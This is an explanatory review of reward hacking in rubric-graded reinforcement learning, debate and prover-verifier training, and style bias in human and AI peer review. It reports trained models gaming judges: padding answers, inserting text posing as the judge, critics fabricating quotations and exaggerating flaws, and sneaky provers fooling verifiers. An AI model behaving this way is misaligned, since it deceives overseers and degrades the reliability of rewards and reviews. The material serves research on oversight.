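A rubric might seem harder to fool than a person's overall impression, because the judge has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, the judge reports $g_k=1$ if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

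$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. If a rubric has two good features weighted 3 and 1 and one fault weighted −1, an answer that has the first feature, lacks the second and contains the fault earns 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either a weak or a strong judge, and compared both judges with a panel of three stronger models. On answers written before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of each.

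Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the last check. They call the share of these credits that the whole panel rejects the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
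| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credits were for things the panel thought the answers didn't do. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with this judge.

The exploitation rate can rise without the model getting worse, because once the model has learned to meet the criteria it can really meet, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the rest, even if they are no more common than before. Better evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. When the weak judge was used in training, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. The weak judge's reward kept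 rising after the peak, so someone watching only that reward would have seen no sign of the decline.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In others, the judge assumed that the answer meant something it never stated. In the rest, the answer discussed the right topic or a related idea without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three groups were almost the same, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

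### Winning on the rubric and losing on quality

A model can also exploit the rubric itself, even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

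The panel also rated the answers without the rubrics, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training had raised the score for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the scores for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the gain adds about 13 points to the score and the loss subtracts less than 0.2.

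The imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list what a good answer should include but not every way an answer could mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline. But several features of form from the first section, such as "states its uncertainty" and "names a test that could refute the claim", would have the same weakness in a rubric, because they reward an answer for including something.

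*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria, because an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points with easy extras. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Its score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

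The researchers had a way to predict this before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test made almost no difference. A paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, so only naming an item had a clear effect. An overseer could run the same check on any rubric before using it as a reward.

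Cutting the answers by 42% didn't improve the physicians' score, so length wasn't the main problem. Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if an answer meets every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric from the first section, suppose we group the dose, the formula, the calculation and the use of the patient's data. The answer with everything right except the dose then earns 0.36 instead of 0.81, but the answer that gives only the correct dose earns 0 instead of 0.19. Grouping therefore reduces credit for a correct answer with little explanation as well as for the false one.

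The paper's full method also adds conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that void a whole group. This method raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. But the untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what the ordinary rubrics required.

Criteria about form can be especially easy to exploit when they appear in many rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of "well-organized", which a model could satisfy on every question by opening with a neat bulleted summary, regardless of its content. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly had a stronger model grade the answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in leniency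 between the two judges would not explain this divergence.

The proposed remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it. On scientific questions, the stronger model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak in ordinary training, and 16.4 points when training ignored about half the criteria.

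### Training against a critic

Debate offers a different remedy, because when a system learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, an opponent can learn to point them out. In an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, and half of those answers were wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the first debater choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward.

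The experiment, from Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems. It worked like this:

1. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a problem. In this role it is the solver.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, criticizes the solution. In this role it is the critic.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
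4. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept it, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The judge never changed during training. The baseline left out the critic, and a third version rewarded the solver directly for matching the true answer. In the other versions, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

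They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ab-cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of correct acceptances, correct rejections, false passes and false rejections. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 75% to 94%, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

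Something similar happened in the baseline, where the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC declined steadily and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training instead of falling.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
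| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. All three versions solved more problems than the judge, which solved 66.7% itself, so a system can learn to outperform its judge even without a critic.

Comparing peak accuracy understates the benefit of debate, because someone without the true answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train the baseline for too long. However, the solver learned more slowly in the debate version, because the researchers used a lower learning rate and spent half the training on the critic. This slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

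Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called problems flawed, but late in training it no longer used the other tricks seen without a critic.

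Kenton and colleagues had the solver write short, numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than in the baseline. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Reward hacking also came faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

### Why the critics needed word limits

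The critic also exploited the judge, which favored length. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

Limiting criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words solved this problem. The critics' hidden reasoning had no such limit, so they could still look for subtle mistakes, but they may not be able to explain one in 150 words. The limit therefore filters criticisms by form, and it lets the solver win when the only good objection is a long one.

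Even with the limits, the critics used bold type and capital letters and called small flaws catastrophic. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward came only from rejections. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations from the solution.

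Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept such behavior in principle, because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. A dishonest critic can still help train the solver. Suppose its bluffing cuts the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 40%, and of wrong solutions from 30% to 10%. The solver is still rewarded more often for correct solutions than for wrong ones, so it can still learn. But an overseer who used the same debate to decide which solutions to believe would reject 60% of the correct ones.

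A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss seems to have made the solver more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticisms. It used a similar setup on easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that the untrained model could already solve and judge most of these problems, so it had little left to learn. Their own critics also learned to bluster on harder problems, so making the problems harder doesn't prevent this.

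A separate test suggests why critics tend to bluster. The researchers used the true answers to train the critic, sometimes to classify solutions as right or wrong and sometimes to convince the judge of the right verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but learned to convince the judge only slowly, so it could often tell whether a solution was right without being able to persuade the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

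### Training for legibility

Researchers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker judge can check, instead of adding a critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary by training a model on grade-school mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution were slower and less accurate than with the untrained model's solutions.

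The alternative used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learned to play two roles, earning the most reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions.

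This addresses the main weakness of a form filter. Training rewards both roles for solutions that look convincing, so good form stops being a sign of correctness and the verifier has to learn to check something else. In one variant, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

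In the main version, people found the helpful solutions easier to judge with each round, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the untrained model's. The model was more accurate than before training but less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

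Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an experiment with this design, in which rewriting made the solutions easier to check without making the system less accurate. The researchers haven't yet measured how much the rewriting helps people. Rewriting also raises the problem of faithfulness, because a clear explanation of a wrong solution could hide the mistake.

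*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the most accurate of 12 models did not produce the most legible reasoning, measured by how useful it was to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness, while two models with accuracies of 51% and 58% ranked highly. Reward models did not score more legible reasoning higher once correctness was accounted for, so training on their scores wouldn't encourage legibility. A filter that favored the most legible reasoning would often select the less accurate models.

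### Training for persuasion

To study persuasion, researchers have deliberately trained models to please a judge regardless of the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change people's views on 707 political issues. The three experiments involved 76,977 people, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

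Further training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting models to use more of the information they could quickly access. Where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

As with the rubrics, the reward favored answers with more information, and the extra information included more false claims. A filter that looks for specific evidence would have trouble with both kinds of answer, because they contain plenty of it. The political experiments don't show which side of an issue is right, though, because a model can use false claims to argue for a sensible policy.

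### Questions without an answer key

A system can search for a judge's mistakes in any subject, so reward hacking should also occur on questions without known answers. It may also spread to them from questions that have answers. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on a fifth of their problems and found that its reward carried over to new problems better when it was based on the judge's decisions than when it was based on the true answers. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas each mathematics problem may require a different skill. If so, a trick that a system learns on algebra problems might also fool the judge on ethics questions.

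The remedies are less likely to carry over to questions without checkable answers. In mathematics, a critic can point to a wrong step and a judge can check it, but in a dispute about values or the interpretation of evidence, the critic may have only another plausible argument. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to separate sound reasoning from persuasion on such questions. Prover-verifier training depends even more on known answers, because the verifier learns from correct and incorrect labels. Kirchner and colleagues say the method also doesn't suit tacit knowledge, because the prover would have no legible solution to learn.

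It is also harder to tell whether reward hacking has happened. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge in place of the true answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did, but strong judges can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubrics. On medical questions, both usually preferred the untrained model. On scientific questions, one judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%, so training would look like a great success by the first judge's ratings and a serious case of reward hacking by the second's.

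Mahmoud and colleagues tested an alternative that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. If the model is really learning, that likelihood should rise. With the weak judge, it stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so the researchers could have used it to decide when to stop training. But they validated the measure against a panel of AI models, and it can't detect a fault that the rubric itself rewards.

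An overseer could also include questions with known answers in the training and track the judge's MCC on those. A falling MCC would be a warning to stop, even if nobody could check the other answers. A steady MCC would be weaker evidence, because the judge might be easier to fool on the questions it can't check, and a capable system might learn to tell the two kinds apart.

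## Peer review by people and by AI systems

Scientific journals and conferences were judging claims without knowing the right answers long before AI developers had to. In peer review, experts in a field decide whether a paper deserves publication. Reviewers rarely repeat the paper's experiments, so they depend on the authors' account of the methods and results. Authors can also adapt to reviewers by reading their reviews, noticing which papers get accepted, and writing the next paper accordingly.

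Peer review is only roughly comparable to AI oversight. A researcher may get a few dozen reviews over several years, while a system in training can get thousands of scores in a day. Researchers also risk their reputations if someone exposes a false claim, but an AI system has no career to lose. Reviewers often know the field about as well as the researchers they review, whereas an overseer may know far less than the AI system. So if form misleads reviewers, it would probably mislead an overseer at least as easily. Peer review is harder to interpret in one respect, because reviewers consider whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is right.

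### How often reviewers agree

Knowing how much reviewers' verdicts vary on the same paper helps to tell whether presentation sways them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has measured this variation twice by sending some submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, which used about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, which covered 882 papers in 2021. The committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

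| 2021 experiment | Second committee accepted | Second committee didn't accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee didn't accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 26%, so reviewing doesn't seem to have become less consistent, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

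The committees agreed least about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Regressional Goodhart would lead us to expect this, since luck contributes most to the highest ratings, but these choices also depended on how many people would find a paper interesting.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Disagreement falls to 16% if we exclude cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. With so many papers near the acceptance threshold, even a slight preference for some feature of form could change many decisions if most reviewers shared it.

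### Length and language in human review

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested one feature of form, length, on reviews rather than papers at NeurIPS 2022. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and senior reviewers to each rate one review, in either its original or its padded version.

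The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. Raters also thought these reviews covered the paper better, by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, and showed a better understanding of it, by 0.25 points. The experiment used only ten reviews, and people may read a review less carefully than a paper. But the padding added no information and raters were randomly assigned to see it, so this is unusually clean evidence that form alone can raise an expert's rating.

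Better writing also earns papers higher ratings. For *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 economics papers by PhD students, most of whom were not native English speakers. Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, never both versions of the same paper. They rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. An earlier experiment that Feld and colleagues discuss found the opposite, but it changed only the concluding sections of four management papers.

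The economists weren't necessarily making a mistake. They typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper, and a well-edited introduction may have helped them find the main point. If so, editing should raise the ratings of good papers and lower those of bad ones, whose faults would also be easier to see. Feld and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the research was, so they couldn't tell whether the editing informed the economists or only impressed them. Besides correcting grammar, the editors reorganized introductions, and their guidelines called for removing unnecessary hedges, although the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

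Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested the effect of grammar alone. They wrote two versions of each of four short research summaries, one in standard academic English and one with mistakes common in second-language writing, such as missing or unnecessary articles. Scholars rated the scientific quality of the nonstandard versions lower, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

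Only 53 people rated any of the four summaries, and because of a mistake in the survey, two of the summaries never appeared in nonstandard English. For the two that appeared in both standard and nonstandard English, the difference in ratings was not significant, and one showed no sign of a difference. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive. They also didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well.

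If the bias is real, reviewers reject some correct work because of how its authors write English, and those authors may know something the reviewers don't. Language models can now correct the grammar, but that may not be enough. In research discussed in Stanford HAI's interview *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools*, ChatGPT only slightly reduced bias against scientists who aren't native English speakers. The bias apparently had less to do with the rules of academic English than with the associations readers made.

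### Complex writing after language models

Once anyone can produce polished prose, reviewers may also lose it as a clue to a paper's quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They used software to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped write. They also measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. For papers posted since 2023, they checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024.

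More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference.

Signaling theory explains why the first relationship would fade when complex prose becomes easy to produce, but it doesn't by itself explain a reversal. Perhaps authors with weaker results relied more heavily on the model. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. If so, it didn't hide the weakness very well, because reviewers were less likely to accept these papers.

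Alternatively, reviewers may have recognized prose that sounded like a language model and marked it down, however good the research was. The study can't rule this out because it measures quality by the reviewers' own decisions. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown what causes the pattern and that their software probably misses authors who heavily edit what the model wrote. Their data also predate the more capable models that researchers use now.

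Complexity is also different from clarity. Feld and colleagues' editors cut unnecessary words and chose familiar ones, which would make a paper easier to follow and lower its complexity score. So the reversal applies to prose that sounds learned, and clear prose may still be a useful sign.

A reviewer who distrusted every AI-assisted paper would still be judging papers by their form. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzed 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. Such distrust would also affect some groups more than others. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions began using language models, their output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

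### AI reviewers and rewritten papers

Conferences that can't find enough reviewers have begun to try AI systems. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems aren't ready to write reviews. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and had a language model rewrite each one in response to an AI review. The model couldn't run new experiments, and nobody checked its work. AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average than the originals, on a scale from 1 to 10.

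Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedges ("may") and more emphatic words ("robust"). But some rewrites also added content, mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A reviewer who believed those additions would have had a reason to raise the score, so the 0.45-point increase reflects both better form and false claims.

The gain is about as large as the extra 0.4 points that economists gave to professionally edited papers. The papers, scales and edits differed too much for a real comparison, but people in a hurry may be just as easy to sway as AI reviewers. Human editing took six hours per paper, while the automatic rewriting cost about 25 cents and raised the scores from all three AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested.

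Baumann and colleagues say that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because different people make different mistakes, whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. Suppose each reviewer's error has a variance of 1 and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *c*. The average of *n* reviews then has an error variance of

$$c+\frac{1-c}{n}$$

With four reviewers, this is 0.40 if *c* is 0.2, and 0.85 if *c* is 0.8. Adding reviewers never brings it below *c*, so a conference that replaced four people with four similar AI systems might learn little more than it would from one of those systems.

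AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Two reviewers can agree because both are right, but then we would expect people to agree with them more often. People don't agree with each other very well either. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575. If each average covered three reviews, the correlation between two individual reviewers would be about

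$$\frac{0.575}{3-2\times0.575}\approx0.31$$

So AI reviewers seem to agree with each other more than human reviewers do, but an AI reviewer and a human seem to agree less than two humans do. This is only a rough comparison between two conferences. If the figure of 0.15 comes from just the 60 papers, its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, which includes 0.31.

The AI reviews were also repetitive. One AI reviewer used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of the papers, while any phrase of this kind appeared in less than 1% of the papers' ordinary ICLR reviews. A question that suits almost any paper can make a review look thorough even if the reviewer has understood little.

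Baumann and colleagues also studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had received both human and AI-generated reviews, according to detection software. They used the AUC to measure how well each kind of score predicted acceptance. The AUC is the chance that a random accepted paper has a higher score than a random rejected one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for average AI scores.

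This comparison probably favors the human reviews. People made the final decisions, and they may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated. About 79% of the conference's reviews had some human input, so a paper's average human score may also have been based on more reviews than its average AI score. The AUC of human scores would also be higher if human reviewers and the decision-makers liked the same writing style.

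### Confident wording and AI reviewers

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, tried to separate style from content more carefully. They took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice, in a confident style and in a hedged one, telling it to preserve the science. Six AI reviewers then scored both versions. In the table, a paper counts as accepted if it scored above 4.5 out of 10.

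| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

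All six models preferred the confident versions. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. The preference was similar for accepted and rejected papers, so it doesn't seem to depend on the quality of the research.

The hedged versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. An ordinary author would therefore lose more by hedging every claim than they would gain by removing their few hedges. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites added hedges and still scored higher, so other changes must have raised the scores by more than the hedges lowered them.

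Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared styles typical of native and non-native writers, and found no significant preference in any AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%. These figures show roughly how often its decisions change for no good reason, which makes the 21.0% to 2.8% split for confidence look more serious.

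The reviewers could tell the two styles apart. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it scored the native version higher nearly seven times as often as it did the non-native version. But the non-native versions were grammatically correct, so the experiment doesn't show how AI reviewers treat the kinds of mistakes in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' summaries.

The confidence experiment also has the usual problem with hedges, which is that changing a hedge changes the claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own paper about how papers written in different styles also differ in research content and quality. In the confident version they "invariably" differ, and in the hedged version they "tend" to. A careful reviewer might want more evidence for the first claim. But in this example that should count against the confident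 version, so it wouldn't explain why the reviewers liked confidence.

### A test that holds the science fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that changing only a paper's presentation can raise the scores AI reviewers give it. They propose that conferences rely on AI reviewers only if changes in presentation don't systematically raise a paper's scores when its scientific content stays the same.

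Anyone running this test has to decide what counts as presentation. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of two programs that predict whether papers will be accepted, uses strict rules. The writer must keep every number, equation, citation and factual statement, leave hedges and words such as "first" or "significantly" exactly as they were, and not present an aim as an achievement. The writer may change other wording, the order of sentences within a paragraph, and the transitions and emphasis. These rules would have excluded the change from "tend" to "invariably".

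One could object that clear writing deserves some credit, since a paper that others can follow is more useful to them, and review forms often ask about clarity. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable, but they oppose unchecked rewriting meant to please an AI reviewer, partly because it makes papers sound alike. Yang and colleagues would let reviewers acknowledge clearer writing, as long as authors can't use presentation to make the science itself seem better.

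A conference could apply this distinction by looking at separate scores for clarity and soundness. Better writing may raise the clarity score, but it shouldn't normally raise the score for the soundness of the method. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, confident wording led to more favorable comments about presentation, which might be fair. But it also led to more favorable comments about the papers' methods, theory and contribution, which the rewording was meant to leave unchanged.

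Even a higher score for soundness can be reasonable. If a reviewer misunderstood how the authors chose their participants, a clearer sentence might remove a justified doubt, and the reviewer should be able to say which sentence it was. A reviewer who finds the study more rigorous than before but can't point to anything that explains why is probably responding to form.

An AI reviewer that gave every paper the same score would pass this test, so conferences also need the reverse test, which changes the science and keeps the presentation as similar as possible. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create 1,164 altered versions of 257 published papers, inserting one contradiction into each version. They argue for judging AI reviewers partly by whether they catch such errors, and less by how closely they imitate human reviews.

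They also mapped how each paper's claims and evidence depend on one another, to compare contradictions of a main claim with contradictions of a minor detail. AI review systems caught a larger share of the contradictions close to the main claims, which is what a conference would want. But people who checked 50 of the contradictions judged that about a third didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, so an AI reviewer might have found some by their awkward form.

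Combining the two tests, by polishing papers that contain planted errors, would be more informative. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the original wording. If it catches only 50% after polishing, the better presentation is making errors harder for it to notice. If it catches 80%, the clearer writing is helping it check the papers, and a sound paper that scores higher after polishing may deserve the higher score.

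### The AAAI trial

AI reviews can also help without producing a score for authors to raise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. In less than a day, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in several stages, could run code and search the literature, and criticized its own draft before finishing. Its reviews were clearly labeled, appeared next to the human ones, and included no score or recommendation.

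Authors and committee members returned 5,834 ratings of human and AI reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI's largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They rated it worse on the other three criteria, as more likely to overemphasize minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was that it was bad at judging how new or important a paper was.

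The length of the AI reviews may have inflated these ratings. People complained that the reviews were too long, and Goldberg and colleagues found that padding alone raised the rating for coverage by 0.83 points on a similar scale, more than the AI's 0.48-point advantage in thoroughness. Length alone seems less likely to make people think that a review had found a technical error, though they may not have checked whether the error was real.

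Authors also tend to dislike reviews that recommend rejecting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated these reviews 1.4 points lower on a 7-point scale than reviews recommending acceptance, even after allowing for differences in quality. The AI reviews made no recommendation, so this penalty did not apply to them. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which may have widened the gap between the ratings of the two kinds of review. The AI's advantages were larger in the authors' ratings than in the committee members'.

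In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues used one language model to plant 783 flaws in published papers and another to check whether the reviews pointed them out. This test didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reviews.

| Planted flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem and claims) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
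| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system was clearly better at finding flaws, and it did best on correctness, where form should matter least. But these figures don't measure how often it raised false objections. The survey suggests that false objections happen, since people thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones.

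Despite their good ratings, the AI reviews had limited influence. Committee members said in only 14% of responses that the AI review had changed how they saw the paper. They said in about 47% that it had found problems a person would have had trouble catching, and in 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The AI reviews' role was close to that of the critic in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

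### Acceptance and truth

Most of these studies compare reviewers' judgments with those of other reviewers, or with decisions the reviewers helped make. Reviewers can reject a correct paper because it is unimportant, badly timed or similar to earlier work, and they can accept one with an error nobody noticed.

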